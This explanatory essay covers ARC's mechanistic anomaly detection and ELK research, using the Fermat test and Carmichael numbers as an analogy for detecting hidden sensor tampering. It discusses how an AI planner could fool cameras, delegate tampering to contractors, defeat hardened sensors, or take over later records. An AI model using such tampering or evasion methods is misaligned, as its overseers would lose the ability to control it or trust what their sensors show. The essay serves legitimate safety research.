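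Christiano's test provides a better answer to Xu. An explanation that appeals to the guard's goal does no harm if the full explanation also contains the physical route from the diamond to the camera. The test can then drop the goal and keep the physical route, which still explains the clean set but not the hacked camera. The danger arises when the predictor itself relies on the goal and skips the physical route, because the model then contains no such route for an explanation to describe.

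A predictor like that would also weaken the argument of Christiano and colleagues that a model must know about tampering to forecast the footage correctly. People correctly predict that shop shelves will be full without knowing how the food gets there. A predictor might likewise correctly predict that the guard will make a diamond appear on camera without having worked out how. This counts as a counterexample in anomaly detection, because the tampering passes as normal, but not in ELK, where the model has to know that its answer is wrong.

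This predictor is rather contrived for the vault's own actions. It receives the full sequence of actions as input, and it would normally have to follow what the actions do to distinguish a sequence that works from one that fails. The shortcut is much more natural when someone else takes the actions.

### Contractors and other AI systems

A plan might be to hire a contractor to provide footage that shows a diamond, or to build a second AI system with that goal. The plan doesn't specify what happens next, so the predictor has to model the contractor's goals and abilities. Different contractors might meet the request in different ways, such as guarding the diamond or holding a picture of it in front of the lens.

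In the Alignment Research Center's post on distinguishing mechanisms, Christiano considers outside agents as a threat to one of his fallback plans. Under that plan, developers harden the sensors until nobody can tamper with them by accident, so any tampering must be deliberate. Christiano hopes that a planner that is trying to tamper can also tell tampering from honest work, even if the predictor cannot. But "build an agent that wants to tamper with the sensors" is always a fairly simple action, so however tough the sensors are, there is some minimum chance that a planner will choose it without itself working out how to tamper.

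He replies that the outside agent must still tamper deliberately. If so, there is an efficient procedure for recognising the tampering. He finds it plausible that the plan can be extended to outside agents if and only if it works without them, so he recommends solving the case without them first. He acknowledges that a full solution must eventually deal with outside agents, but thinks separate tactics can often handle them, so it would be a mistake to abandon an approach too early because of them.

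This is sensible advice on what to work on first, because a detector that can't recognise the vault's own hacking is unlikely to recognise a contractor's. But it isn't an adequate answer to the counterexample, because a procedure for recognising tampering can exist without the detector being able to use it. The contractor knows about the picture in front of the lens, but developers have no access to the contractor's brain. The second AI system may not exist yet when the detector has to evaluate the plan. The detector can examine only the first system. If that system's predictor simulates the contractor in enough detail to include the decision to use a picture, a detector that solves the base case might find the tampering inside the simulation. If the predictor relies only on the generalisation that contractors usually deliver, it contains no representation of the tampering for the detector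 to find.

Delegation also brings back the earlier dilemma. If nobody in the clean set ever hired anyone, the detector may flag an honest locksmith. If the clean set contains many honest contractors, "someone competent took the job" may become part of the normal reason, and a dishonest contractor passes. Another of ARC's ideas, deleting parts of a plan to expose half-finished tampering, is also less promising here, because a hiring process with steps missing usually produces no contractor.

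Christiano's separate tactics include supervising the AI system's actions closely for signs of delegation, and having friendly AI systems delegate in the same way to defend the sensors. Supervision has a good chance of working when delegation leaves contracts and payments that people can read. But the vault is meant to carry out plans that people can't follow step by step, and one of those plans could contain hidden instructions for building another agent. Developers could forbid every plan that might set another agent to work, but that would also rule out useful plans such as calling the police.

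## Primes and Carmichael numbers: two mechanisms that pass one test

A detector can miss tampering that works differently from honest success if nobody can compute which of the two produced a given result. In simple cases, this is easy to compute. If a program outputs 1 when either A or B is true, evaluating A and B separately shows which mechanism was at work. In his 2022 post for the Alignment Research Center, Christiano looks for a case where no such check exists. His best candidate is an old test for prime numbers that certain composite numbers also pass.

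### The Fermat test and the numbers that fool it

Two numbers are equal modulo *n*, written *x* ≡ *y* (mod *n*), if they leave the same remainder when divided by *n*. Fermat's little theorem says that if *n* is prime, then *a*ⁿ ≡ *a* (mod *n*) for every whole number *a*. The Fermat test turns the theorem into a check:

1. Pick a random whole number *a* smaller than *n*.
2. Compute *a*ⁿ modulo *n*.
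3. Pass *n* if the result is *a*.

The second step is fast even when *n* has hundreds of digits, because repeated squaring computes the *n*th power in a number of multiplications that grows with the number of digits.

A prime always passes, and most composite numbers soon fail. MIT's lecture notes *Primality proving* (2025) give the example of 91 (7 × 13). Dividing 2⁹¹ by 91 leaves a remainder of 37 instead of 2, so 91 can't be prime. The number 341 (11 × 31) passes with *a* = 2 but fails with *a* = 3. A few composite numbers, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every *a*. The first five are 561, 1105, 1729, 2465 and 2821.

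A whole number *n* greater than 1 passes for every *a* exactly when it meets both of the conditions in MathWorld's *Korselt's Criterion*:

- *n* has no repeated prime factor;
- for every prime *p* that divides *n*, *p* − 1 divides *n* − 1.

Christiano's post mentions only the second condition, which isn't enough on its own. The number 9 meets it, since its only prime factor is 3 and 2 divides 8. However, 9 fails the test because 2⁹ leaves a remainder of 8 rather than 2 when divided by 9.

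The two conditions are sufficient. If a prime *p* divides *n* but not *a*, Fermat's theorem gives *a*^(*p*−1) ≡ 1 (mod *p*). If *n* − 1 is a multiple of *p* − 1, then *a*^(*n*−1) ≡ 1 (mod *p*) as well, and multiplying by *a* gives *a*ⁿ ≡ *a* (mod *p*). If *p* divides *a*, both sides are 0 modulo *p*. Every prime factor of *n* therefore divides *a*ⁿ − *a*, and because these primes are different, so does their product *n*.

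A prime meets the conditions trivially, because its only prime factor is itself. A Carmichael number such as 561 meets them by coincidence. Its prime factors are 3, 11 and 17, and 560 happens to be divisible by 2, 10 and 16. Conrad's *Carmichael Numbers and Korselt's Criterion* proves that every Carmichael number has at least three prime factors, so several such coincidences have to occur together, which is rare. There are infinitely many Carmichael numbers, but the MIT notes count only 20,138,200 below 10²¹, about one for every trillion primes.

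### From numbers to plans

Christiano compares the Fermat test to a predictor whose sensors usually show smiling human faces. The comparison carries over to the vault as follows.

| Number theory | The vault |
|---|---|
| A whole number | A plan |
| The Fermat test | The predictor, together with the rating of its footage |
| Random numbers that pass | The clean set |
| A prime | A plan that keeps the diamond safe |
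| A Carmichael number | A plan that tampers with the camera |
| A search for a number that passes and has some further property | Planning for a demanding goal |
| A better test for primes | A discriminator |

Suppose people had noticed that random numbers sometimes pass the Fermat test and came up with the idea of a prime to explain it. They now want a large prime with some property *P*, so they have an AI system search for a number that has *P* and passes the test. If *P* is rare among primes but common among composite numbers, the search may well return a Carmichael number.

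For example, let *P* be the property of being equal to 1296*k*³ + 396*k*² + 36*k* + 1 for some positive whole number *k*. The search succeeds at *k* = 1, which gives 1729, a number that passes for every *a*. It can also return 294,409, from *k* = 6. But the formula is (6*k* + 1)(12*k* + 1)(18*k* + 1) multiplied out, so none of its values is prime. Chernick published this product in 1939, and Conrad recommends it as a convenient way to make large Carmichael numbers. Carmichael numbers are rare among random numbers, but a search that doesn't choose at random can still find them.

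In principle, Christiano's test for the normal reason handles this case. The explanation "*n* is prime" accounts for practically every pass on the clean set, so the detector can drop Carmichael numbers from the explanation. The remaining explanation doesn't cover 1729, so the detector should flag it. But to discover this, the detector must work out whether 1729 is prime. That is easy for a four-digit number, but a detector that has only the Fermat test cannot do it for a number with several hundred digits.

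In the comments on his post, Christiano described more exactly what would count as a counterexample. Suppose a function *f* outputs 1 on more than a tenth of random inputs, and a heuristic argument explains this rate on the grounds that a property φ holds for a tenth of inputs and *f* outputs 1 whenever φ holds. Then *f* is a counterexample if no similarly simple argument explains the rate without using φ, and φ cannot be checked efficiently for a single input. For the Fermat test, φ is primality and the rate is lower, about 1/ln *n*. Christiano knew of no way to show that the test passes about this often without first establishing how common primes are, so it seems fair to say that numbers usually pass because they are prime.

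Primes and Carmichael numbers pass the test by meeting the same two conditions, so a builder might reply that there is only one mechanism. Christiano was looking for a precise sense in which these two mechanisms aren't distinct but tampering and honest success are. The shared conditions alone don't provide it. Estimating how often a random number meets them still requires counting the primes. And if a single mechanism in the vault covered both a safe diamond and a hacked camera, the detector would pass the hacked camera.

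### Better tests for primes

Carmichael numbers are not a full counterexample because efficient tests distinguish them from primes. The most widely used is the Miller–Rabin test, which relies on square roots of 1. If *x*² ≡ 1 modulo a prime *p*, then *p* divides (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1), so it divides one of the factors. This means 1 has only two square roots modulo an odd prime, 1 and −1, but it has others modulo a composite number such as 561.

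The test writes *n* − 1 as an odd number times a power of 2. It raises a random *a* to the odd number, modulo *n*, and then squares the result repeatedly. If *n* is prime, the sequence either starts at 1 or contains −1 just before its first 1. Any other pattern proves that *n* is composite.

With *n* = 561 and *a* = 2, the odd number is 35, because 560 = 16 × 35. The 35th power of 2 is 263 modulo 561, the 70th is 166, the 140th is 67 and the 280th is 1. So 67 is a square root of 1 but is neither 1 nor 560 (which is −1 modulo 561), and 561 must be composite. The Fermat test misses this because it checks only the 560th power. The number 67 can also be used to find factors of 561. Since 67² − 1 = 66 × 68 is a multiple of 561, 66 and 68 each share a factor with 561, which is 33 for 66 and 17 for 68.

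MIT's notes prove that for any odd composite number, at least three quarters of the possible values of *a* expose it. The probability that twenty independent choices all fail to expose it is therefore below one in a trillion. With the Fermat test, trying more values of *a* never exposes a Carmichael number.

Another test, AKS, takes its name from Agrawal, Kayal and Saxena. It replaces the number *a* with the expression *a* + *X*, where *X* is a variable. If *n* is prime, then

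(*a* + *X*)ⁿ ≡ *a* + *X*ⁿ (mod *n*),

because *n* divides every coefficient between the first and the last. Setting *X* to 0 gives back the Fermat test, so this is a stricter version of the same condition. With *n* = 561 and *a* = 1, the coefficient of *X*³ on the left is 561 × 560 × 559 / 6, which leaves 187 when divided by 561. The right-hand side has no *X*³ term, so 561 is composite.

For a large *n*, the expansion has too many terms to write out. A randomised version of AKS sets *X*ʳ = 1 for some small *r*, so higher powers reduce to lower ones and only *r* coefficients remain. A composite *n* still fails with high probability. *On a Modification of the Agrawal-Biswas Primality Test* (2018) combines a randomised test of this family with Miller–Rabin. The combination is slower than Miller–Rabin alone but more accurate.

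Miller (1976), in *Riemann's Hypothesis and Tests for Primality*, gave a test that needs no randomness but relies on an unproved conjecture, the extended Riemann hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, trying a limited range of values of *a* settles whether *n* is prime. Lenstra (1979), in *Miller's Primality Test*, showed that it is enough to assume the hypothesis for certain Dirichlet L-functions, which encode how primes are distributed among the possible remainders.

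On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis for all Dirichlet L-functions, found with Anthropic's AI model Claude. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) records the computer checks that confirmed it. According to PrimePages' *Miller's test*, the hypothesis implies that trying every *a* below 2(ln *n*)² is enough to determine whether *n* is prime, which means fewer than a million values for a 300-digit number. Discriminators for primes did not depend on this proof, because the original AKS test, published in 2004, is efficient in theory, uses no randomness and relies on no unproved hypothesis.

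### Having a discriminator and being able to find one

These tests show that a discriminator exists, but a developer also has to be able to find it. In 1899, Korselt published the exact conditions for passing the Fermat test. Knowing them didn't give mathematicians an efficient test, because checking them requires the prime factors of *n*, and anyone who has those already knows whether *n* is prime. Efficient tests that handle Carmichael numbers arrived only in the 1970s, so for about 75 years people understood both mechanisms but had no efficient general way to tell which one made a large number pass.

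Benton, in *All of Joe Benton's Comments + Replies*, separates two claims that Christiano sometimes conflates in his post. The first is that, for a given model, some efficient program can identify which mechanism is at work on each input. The second is that an efficient procedure can produce such a program for any model. The second claim implies the first, and it is the one a developer with a new predictor needs. For primes, mathematicians have such a program, but nobody has a general procedure that would have produced it from the Fermat test.

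Christiano replied that the second claim is too strong as stated, because someone could have deliberately scrambled the model. He would allow the procedure some advice, meaning extra information that is no harder to learn than the model. For primes, he wants a program that produces a correct primality test from the Fermat test, an explanation of why numbers pass it, and advice shorter than the two combined. Without the length limit, the advice could simply be the Miller–Rabin test. The limit is severe here because the Fermat test takes only a few lines and the better tests are longer. A predictor with billions of parameters would allow much longer advice, though its discriminator might also be far larger.

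The advice might specify which parts of the model to randomize. This works for a matrix problem that Christiano also discusses. The matrix has a row for each worker and a column for each job, with a nonzero number where the worker can do the job and 0 elsewhere. A perfect matching gives every worker a different job. The determinant adds or subtracts one term for each perfect matching, so it can be 0 either because there is no perfect matching or because there are several and their terms happen to cancel.

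With two workers, the table with rows (2, 3) and (4, 6) has determinant 2 × 6 − 3 × 4 = 0. Both matchings are possible, but their terms cancel. The table with rows (2, 3) and (0, 0) also has determinant 0, but there the second worker can't do either job, so there is no matching. We can tell the two cases apart without finding a matching, by replacing the nonzero entries with new random numbers from a large range and recalculating the determinant. It will still be 0 if there is no matching, but almost certainly not if the terms had merely canceled.

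The same advice doesn't help with the Fermat test, because the only random part is *a*, and a Carmichael number passes for every *a*. Christiano thinks some other short piece of advice might work, particularly for AKS. This seems reasonable, since AKS follows the same steps as the Fermat test with a polynomial in place of a number. But someone still has to think of using polynomials and of reducing their exponents modulo some number. Christiano adds that even short advice might be harder for training to find than the Fermat test was.

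A detector can also look inside the calculation, which sometimes helps. A program that computes 2⁵⁶¹ modulo 561 by working through the binary digits of 561 from the left gets 67 for the 140th power, then squares it to get 1 for the 280th. When the modulus is prime, only 1 and −1 square to 1, so a detector that had learned this regularity would flag 561. But the Fermat test never checks for it, so the detector would have to find this relation among all the others in the calculation. And a program that instead multiplies together the 1st, 16th, 32nd and 512th powers gets the same answer without ever computing 67.

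An AI system that can help prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis could presumably rediscover Miller–Rabin. That would make the problem less pressing in practice, but ARC wants a worst-case method, which has to find the discriminator for every model and can't count on a new mathematical discovery each time. Christiano concentrates on primes because he considers them the case "where the situation seems most hopeless". Mechanically deriving a better test from the Fermat test would seem to reveal something fundamental about primes without using any facts about numbers, which he calls a tall order.

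### Is this only a lack of capability?

A commenter on Christiano's post argued that the example shows a limit on what the AI system can do, and has little to do with alignment. If nobody knows about a kind of tampering called "etheric interference" and it leaves no trace in the training data, an AI system can't learn to recognise it, just as a system that has never seen a Carmichael number can't learn to reject one. The remedy would be to catch an instance and train on it. And an AI system can hardly tamper with the camera by a method it doesn't know about.

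Christiano was worried about tampering that the predictor foresees but can't identify as tampering. He wasn't worried about tampering that it can't foresee, because a planner has no reason to choose a plan unless the predictor forecasts that it will work. A system that runs the Fermat test will predict correctly that 561 passes, so a search through random numbers can find 561 and return it. In the same way, a planner can try plans until the predictor forecasts footage of a diamond. The predictor can be right about the footage every time without providing a way to tell which plans hack the camera.

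This answers the part of the objection about unknown methods. Training on examples of tampering is a more promising remedy, but people would first have to notice the tampering. Even many correctly labelled primes and Carmichael numbers would help only if training could find a test like Miller–Rabin.

The commenter also doubted that any realistic predictor could be so opaque, because a model that simulates events step by step should go through different internal states when someone tampers with the camera, and good enough tools for inspecting the model should reveal the difference. Christiano suggested that the predictor might be something like a scrambled physics simulation that nobody can follow. But he agreed that this would be a bizarre model, and said that his "single lame example" felt extremely unlike sensor tampering. The Fermat test shows that a computation can respond to a hidden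 property without making it easy to read off, but it gives little reason to think that a model of cameras and diamonds would be like that.

There is also a dispute about what to call this failure. In a sense, such a predictor doesn't know whether the diamond is there, and so couldn't honestly tell us. The case therefore counts as a failure of anomaly detection but not of ELK. Christiano argues in the Alignment Research Center post that people should want to avoid the outcome whatever it is called, because a competent AI system would still be taking creative actions that disempower them. He is wary of excluding the case on the grounds that the predictor lacks "knowledge" when nobody can define the word, since people could then exclude any awkward failure the same way.

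### The odds on the conjecture

In 2022 ARC's preferred plan rested on the conjecture that an efficient procedure can tell apart any two sufficiently distinct mechanisms. Christiano had some reason to believe it, since he knew of no function with two clearly distinct mechanisms and no known discriminator. It also seemed odd to him that a computation's output could depend on structure that no one could detect.

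Primes and determinants weaken that intuition. The Miller–Rabin test can show that a number has factors without finding them, and a determinant can show that a matching exists without producing one. If a calculation can respond to a structure without making it explicit, perhaps another can do so without revealing which structure it was. The conjecture also covers every circuit, meaning any computation built from simple logical steps, so it would have consequences for number theory and dynamical systems as well as neural networks. Christiano gave about a 20% chance that some formal version is both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering, which he considered high enough to keep working on it.

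Those odds cover two requirements, that a discriminator always exists and that it can be found, and a formal version could meet only one of them. A theorem that a discriminator always exists would be remarkable, but it wouldn't protect the vault without a way to find one. Christiano still gave priority to the question of existence. If discriminators don't always exist, he expected that researchers should be able to find a counterexample, and if discriminators do always exist, the reason they exist might suggest how to find them.

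Benton expected the general claim about existence to be false, but thought it must hold for sensor tampering if anyone is to align a system capable of tampering. Benton therefore hoped that tampering has some special feature a detector could use, but was not sure what that feature might be. Neither view is easy to test while the conjecture has not been stated exactly.

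## What follows if the mechanisms cannot be told apart

If no efficient procedure can distinguish tampering from honest success, mechanistic anomaly detection fails. In the Alignment Research Center post on distinguishing mechanisms, Christiano argues that most other ways of aligning AI systems would also be at risk of failing. If he is right, the counterexample would not be a reason to switch to another method, and researchers would need to find some fact about tampering other than its having a different mechanism.

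This argument holds only if tampering itself is indistinguishable from honest success, which is a stronger premise than the failure of ARC's general conjecture. One indistinguishable pair of mechanisms in number theory would refute the conjecture without affecting methods that don't rely on it. When a reader asked whether ELK requires telling mechanisms apart, Christiano replied that ARC's current approach does, but that another approach might not.

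### Honest training, interpretability and debate

Any method that picks plans by their predicted consequences relies more on this distinction as its task gets harder. Suppose that one random plan in a billion keeps the diamond safe and one in a trillion fakes the footage. About one in a thousand good-looking plans is then a fake. If better thieves reduce the share that keeps the diamond safe to one in ten trillion, ten out of eleven good-looking plans are fakes. Christiano's Alignment Research Center post on explaining model behaviour expects bad actions to eventually outnumber good ones as hostile AI systems become more sophisticated.

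The usual obstacle to training an honest reporter is that people can't label the cases in which tampering fools them. But even if developers had a correct label for every plan, training would not produce an honest reporter. By assumption, no efficient program gives the right answers, so no setting of the reporter's weights does either. Christiano concludes that every approach in the ELK report would fail.

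This step is sound, but a developer might not need a discriminator. The vault could accept only plans that come with a proof that they are honest. Such proofs may be easy to check even if nothing can tell honest plans from dishonest ones without them, just as a large number can come with a short proof that it is prime. The vault would have to discard every good plan for which it can't find a proof, which makes the system less competitive but prevents undetected tampering.

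Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, helps when a discriminator exists but no training signal would reward it, because researchers can look for the relevant part of the model and read it. If no efficient discriminator exists, the model has no such part. Researchers couldn't use their understanding of the rest of the model to sort plans quickly either, because any procedure that did so would be an efficient discriminator. They might still find out that a predictor is opaque in this way and refuse to plan with it, in which case they would again lose ability but keep the diamond.

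The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) newer approach may be less exposed to this problem. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, Winer describes estimating how often a model would cause a catastrophe and then training the model to lower that estimate. Researchers can sometimes estimate a rate without recognising individual cases. The approach still needs a definition of a good outcome, but Winer allows that definition to be too slow to use in practice. But a low rate on ordinary inputs gives little assurance about plans that a search selects because their footage looks good, so the estimate would have to cover those plans.

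Debate and amplification break hard questions into parts that people can judge. In debate, AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. In amplification, a person answers a question with the help of many AI assistants, each working on a part. These methods might teach people whatever the predictor has learned, but Christiano and colleagues see no reason to expect this to be affordable. They compare a future version of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, with a model that can also break down and explain why a protein folds as it does. The second model might cost far more to train.

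To stay competitive, people would have to search for whatever hypothesis most improves their predictions. That hypothesis might amount to an instruction to run an opaque model and trust its output, in which case they would be back to planning with a predictor they can't question. They could instead accept only hypotheses they understand. The resulting system would plan less well, but it need not deceive them. Christiano therefore thinks that debate and amplification may fail only by being uncompetitive, even in the worst case. He warns that without coordination, a large enough competitive disadvantage could itself be catastrophic, since other developers might deploy the opaque system anyway.

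Recursive reward modelling, in which people evaluate an AI system's work with the help of other AI systems trained in the same way, could succeed where debate fails. This would require people and their AI helpers to protect the sensors from an attacker that uses opaque predictors, even if the defenders can't use such predictors. Christiano finds this very plausible but thinks it needs further assumptions about the world.

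Some researchers study how training shapes a model's habits and values, but good values wouldn't be enough either. A planner that wants to protect the diamond still has to choose among plans that produce identical footage, and it can't avoid a kind of tampering that neither it nor its predictor can recognise. It could limit itself to plans it understands, but that would make it somewhat less capable. If planning with an opaque predictor works well, Christiano expects the problem to return, either because developers build such planners or because training produces one inside a network.

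### Making tampering harder than the task

One fallback is to make tampering so hard that a search for plans that produce good footage finds honest ones first. Developers would install many redundant sensors, study how each could fail, and attack them to find weaknesses. They could use AI systems for this work, so people would have help against a superior planner. AI systems that plan with opaque predictors would then be competing against all the other AI systems.

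The defenders also only have to judge whether a particular record of actions and observations might result from tampering, and they can reject anything that looks unnecessarily odd. They don't need a sensor that reliably detects a robot rebellion. Christiano points out that it is hard to imagine a human rebellion today succeeding without leaving a trace.

A commenter on the post suggested a way to harden the vault. The diamond would contain a light-powered security tag that holds a cryptographic secret. A laser would send challenges to the tag, and a high-speed camera would record its answers. Each answer would be a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the tag holds the secret without revealing it. A recording of an untouched diamond couldn't answer new challenges. To fool the system, a thief would have to extract the secret, move the tag into a fake or divert the signals between two camera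 frames. The commenter thought designers could make this extremely hard, though not physically impossible.

The tag would defeat a simple picture in front of the lens, but it proves only that something with access to the secret is answering. Light travels 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, so a stolen diamond could answer through a relay prepared in advance, unless the system times the replies very precisely. An attacker could also leave the tag alone and take over the computer that checks its answers. The commenter was unsure whether the idea would extend much beyond a diamond in a vault, and it is hard to see what tag could certify that a person is happy and healthy.

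The attack on the computer is an example of a more general weakness. Developers harden the sensors they have in mind, but the search optimises whatever the predictor has learned to forecast. During training, the camera's signal always matches the record stored in the data centre, so the data don't determine which of the two the predictor is forecasting. If it forecasts the stored record, any successful robot rebellion could erase the evidence by rewriting that record, however good the cameras were.

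Extra sensors may not help against a capable system. ARC's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* considers hiding sensors from the AI system, but the system might find them or infer their likely positions from what the developers did in the past. Developers could instead ask the predictor what a sensor would have shown if they had installed one. But a system that tampers with every sensor it finds would have tampered with that one too, so the predictor may correctly forecast a faked reading.

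Experiments after the fact can also mislead. Suppose developers treat a vault as suspect if a short series of actions would produce evidence of tampering. In an illustration from ARC, tampering takes 100 steps, plus ten for every step needed to undo it. If a system spends 2,100 steps tampering with a vault, exposing the tampering takes 200 steps. In an untouched vault, a system could tamper from scratch and produce equally alarming evidence in little more than 100 steps, so the untouched vault would look more suspicious than the heavily tampered one.

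Developers might also alter a plan slightly, hoping to turn a hidden hack into a visible one, such as one that makes a camera show something physically impossible. The breaker can respond with a plan that first installs a device to cut power to the AI system's motors unless its next 50,000 actions match a code computed from them in advance. Any alteration then stops the plan before it tampers with anything.

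Even if hardening succeeded, the most capable AI systems would still be searching for ways to tamper, and only the balance of physical power would stop them. Christiano worries that one mistaken assumption or outside shock could upset that balance. He calls this a vague unease that careful thought about the actual risks might dispel.

### Making tampering impossible by accident

Christiano's second fallback, which outside agents such as contractors complicate, is to harden the sensors until nobody can fool them by accident, and then to detect deliberate attempts. Protecting a camera from random actions is much easier than protecting it from a powerful planner. If tampering plans still turn up, something must be suggesting them more often than chance would. Developers would then examine the proposer, the part of the system that suggests plans for the predictor to evaluate.

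The sensors would have to withstand more than random actions, because any proposer that suggests coherent plans makes both tampering and honest success more likely. They would also have to be harder to fool when more plans are searched. If one random plan in a trillion fools them, a search through a quadrillion random plans will find about a thousand that do.

The main difficulty is that the proposer may not distinguish the mechanisms either. If a predictor can forecast good footage without separating them, a proposer may be able to suggest successful plans without doing so. It might have learned only which features high-scoring plans tend to share. Christiano considers this the likely blocker but notes that the primality example doesn't easily carry over to proposers, which may mean that proposers are fundamentally different from predictors. For instance, if a proposer made Carmichael numbers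 by multiplying Chernick's three factors, a detector could notice that it had computed the factors. If it used the multiplied-out formula, it would never compute them, although a detector could easily factor that particular formula.

This fallback would still narrow the problem, because the breaker would have to describe a proposer that finds tampering plans far more often than chance and contains nothing a detector could use to recognise them. The Fermat test example doesn't include such a proposer, since it needs only a test and a random search.

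### Checking that the model knows

The last fallback is to give up on a detector that works for every predictor and build one that works when the model knows what is happening. Developers would need a definition of knowledge under which any dangerous system knows that it is disempowering people, and a detector that catches tampering when the model knows about it. They would also have to check that their own model understands its situation well enough for the detector to apply.

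Christiano sketches two ways to do this. The first is to require a mechanical understanding of the things the model predicts, and to monitor whether the model has it. He suspects that primes are hard to recognise because being prime is more like a raw fact about the world, with little internal structure. Replacing a diamond involves a thief, a fake and a pedestal, and a model with a mechanical understanding would keep track of them. The second is to define knowledge by the ability to answer certain questions honestly, and to monitor how hard it is for the model to do so, so that developers would notice if it became hard.

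Neither sketch includes a usable definition. Christiano and colleagues give only informal signs that a model knows a fact. For example, the fact has observable effects that people roughly understand, and the model can predict how people would talk about it. Another sign is that some feature of the model's computation reliably tracks the fact and thereby improves the model's predictions. They don't know how to test for these signs in an arbitrary model. An indistinguishable case would also lack this internal feature, at least in any form a detector could read.

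Monitoring the model's answers has a further weakness, because a model may correctly answer every question that people can check and still be unable to recognise an advanced hack. Developers would need some reason to think that its understanding extends to the cases they can't check. If they had a reliable test of this and the model failed it, they could decline to use the model. They would lose a useful planner but learn of the danger in time.

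### Tampering without knowing it

It may seem contradictory for a system to carry out an elaborate deception without knowing it. Another commenter asked how people could tell the mechanisms apart if the AI system couldn't, even in principle. If people can't either, the commenter added, perhaps their request is incoherent and they should ask for something else. Christiano thinks that if faces were to the camera as primes are to the Fermat test, the model would have an extremely weak grasp of what a face is.

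Tampering can happen without any part of the vault's system recognising it, because the search keeps whichever plan has the highest predicted rating. Natural selection similarly produced insects that look like leaves without any understanding of how birds see. A distinction can also be coherent even if it is slow to compute. Mathematicians had a clear definition of primes long before they had fast tests for them. The diamond's owner can still discover a theft by opening the vault, even if nobody could have recognised the plan as tampering beforehand.

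But if the predictor can also forecast what the owner will find, developers can compare that forecast with the predicted footage and reject plans where the two disagree. The threat is then limited to tampering that makes no difference to anything the predictor can forecast. An ordinary theft would rarely qualify if the predictor's forecasts extend beyond the camera. ARC imagines an attack that might qualify, in which an army of tiny machines replaces everything in the room with copies that look the same from outside and fakes the result of any experiment, quickly making a yolk if someone breaks an egg. A takeover that controlled every later record might also qualify.

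## Good outcomes reached in new ways

A detector that recognises every kind of tampering would still be of little use if it also flagged honest plans whenever they worked in a new way. In the Alignment Research Center's 2022 proposal, Christiano calls this problem "much more severe" than the false alarms that come from many small reasons. Making ε smaller doesn't help, because a mechanism that never operated on the clean set contributes nothing to the behaviour there, so the test can always drop it.

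### A clever defence, a glider gun and a cure

In Christiano's example, the diamond can appear safe because nobody tries to steal it, because a defence stops someone who tries, or because someone tampers with the sensors. Suppose the clean set contains no attempted robberies. The predictor may still model exactly how a defence would stop a robber. But the absence of robbers explains almost all the clean cases by itself, so a plausibly good sub-explanation can leave the defence out. When the AI system stops its first robber, that sub-explanation doesn't cover the result, and the detector flags the defence just as it would flag sensor tampering.

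The same thing happens in the Game of Life. The explanation of the paired sensor readings begins with a glider that happens to be in the random starting grid. ARC supposes that a glider gun forms and sends a series of gliders past A and B. A real glider causes each pair of readings, but it wasn't in the starting grid, so the explanation doesn't apply. An anomaly detector is right to flag these readings, but the scientists wanted a glider detector. They could add examples of glider guns to the clean set if they had trustworthy ones. However, such guns might appear only in worlds that also contain complex AI systems, which could tamper with the sensors well enough to fool whoever labels the examples.

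In a more dramatic case from the former ARC researcher, a robber sends a swarm of nanobots, which nobody used in the clean set, to carry off the diamond. The AI system builds its own swarm and shoots down the nanobots carrying the diamond, which falls back into place without leaving the vault. The cameras work throughout and show a real diamond. The researcher finds it hard to believe that anyone can draw a boundary that counts this as the usual reason and still excludes a hacked camera.

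In a comment on the Alignment Research Center post, Vaniver argued that such cases are typical of the ones that matter. People would want a capable AI to find a safe cure for an untreatable cancer, and the drug couldn't work "for the normal reason" because there are no earlier cures to compare it with. Christiano replied that the patient should appear on camera for the normal reason but doesn't have to remain healthy for the normal reason. Light from a living patient should reach the lens in the usual way, even if the drug keeping the patient alive is entirely new. Vaniver had already accepted that "is the patient healthy?" might have a normal reason of this kind, but doubted that the idea would extend to something like the design of a Dyson sphere, a structure built around a star to collect its energy.

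Leaving the planner out of the comparison doesn't fully separate these two parts. Filan asked Xu about an AI system that has always protected the diamond by building walls, until the devil appears and the system must win a game of chess to keep the diamond safe. The detector could ignore the new thinking about chess by examining only the predictor. But the predictor's forecast still depends on the game, and Xu agreed that winning it is probably a different mechanism from building a wall.

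### What an alarm on every novelty is good for

A detector that flags all these cases could still protect against a scheming model. If such a model starts acting against its owners, they need to know that its behaviour has changed, and a false alarm means they have to carry out an inspection. Christiano suggests that developers could flag every unfamiliar situation and supervise the system more closely there, provided they can judge the flagged cases and tolerate the delay.

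Solving ELK requires more than detecting anomalies. Suppose the AI system proposes two plans that nobody can understand. One uses nanobots to rescue the diamond, and the other hacks the cameras. If the detector flags both, the owner learns that both are new but not which one saves the diamond. Rejecting both is safe but lets the robber take the diamond. ARC therefore regards an anomaly detector as potentially useful but not as a solution to ELK.

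Christiano points out that even this limited detector would let an AI system use plans that people don't understand. A plan can be far beyond human ability and still make the diamond appear on camera by a familiar mechanism. How much the detector allows depends on how the system's reasoning is organised. Xu told Filan that the whole approach would most likely fail. But if it worked at all, Xu expected it to handle new situations too, and would have been surprised to get only the limited version.

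### How common the false alarms would be

Staff at ARC agreed that a detector based only on examples would sometimes flag harmless novelty, but they disagreed about how often. The former ARC researcher expected constant false alarms, for instance whenever a robber brought a slightly different drill. Others thought that if the AI system was otherwise benign, only something much more outlandish would trigger one. The researcher wasn't sure the disagreement was meaningful, since nobody had an algorithm whose false alarms they could count.

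As in Xu's example of addition, much depends on whether a mechanism in the explanation, such as a steel door resisting drills, is broad enough to cover the new case. *MAD Agenda* predicts that many inputs in deployment will differ somewhat from those in training, and concludes that a method that flags a large share of them is unacceptable.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* describes experiments with simpler detectors, which use a model's internal features to flag cases that differ substantially from its training environment. The detectors separated normal from anomalous cases well on some tasks, but none worked across all the models and tasks. They don't use heuristic explanations, so these results aren't direct evidence about ARC's proposal.

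### Where the histories of two sensors meet

With only one sensor, Christiano thinks the problem can't be fixed. The normal reason for the sensor's reading includes everything that led up to it, from the absence of robbers to the light entering the lens, and nothing marks the diamond as the step that matters. A second sensor could help to locate it. Suppose the diamond sits on a pressure plate as well as in front of a camera. Christiano draws the causes of the two readings as a graph:

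- If nobody tries to steal the diamond, it is safe. If a clever defence stops a robber, it is also safe.
- If the diamond is safe, the camera shows it and the plate registers its weight.
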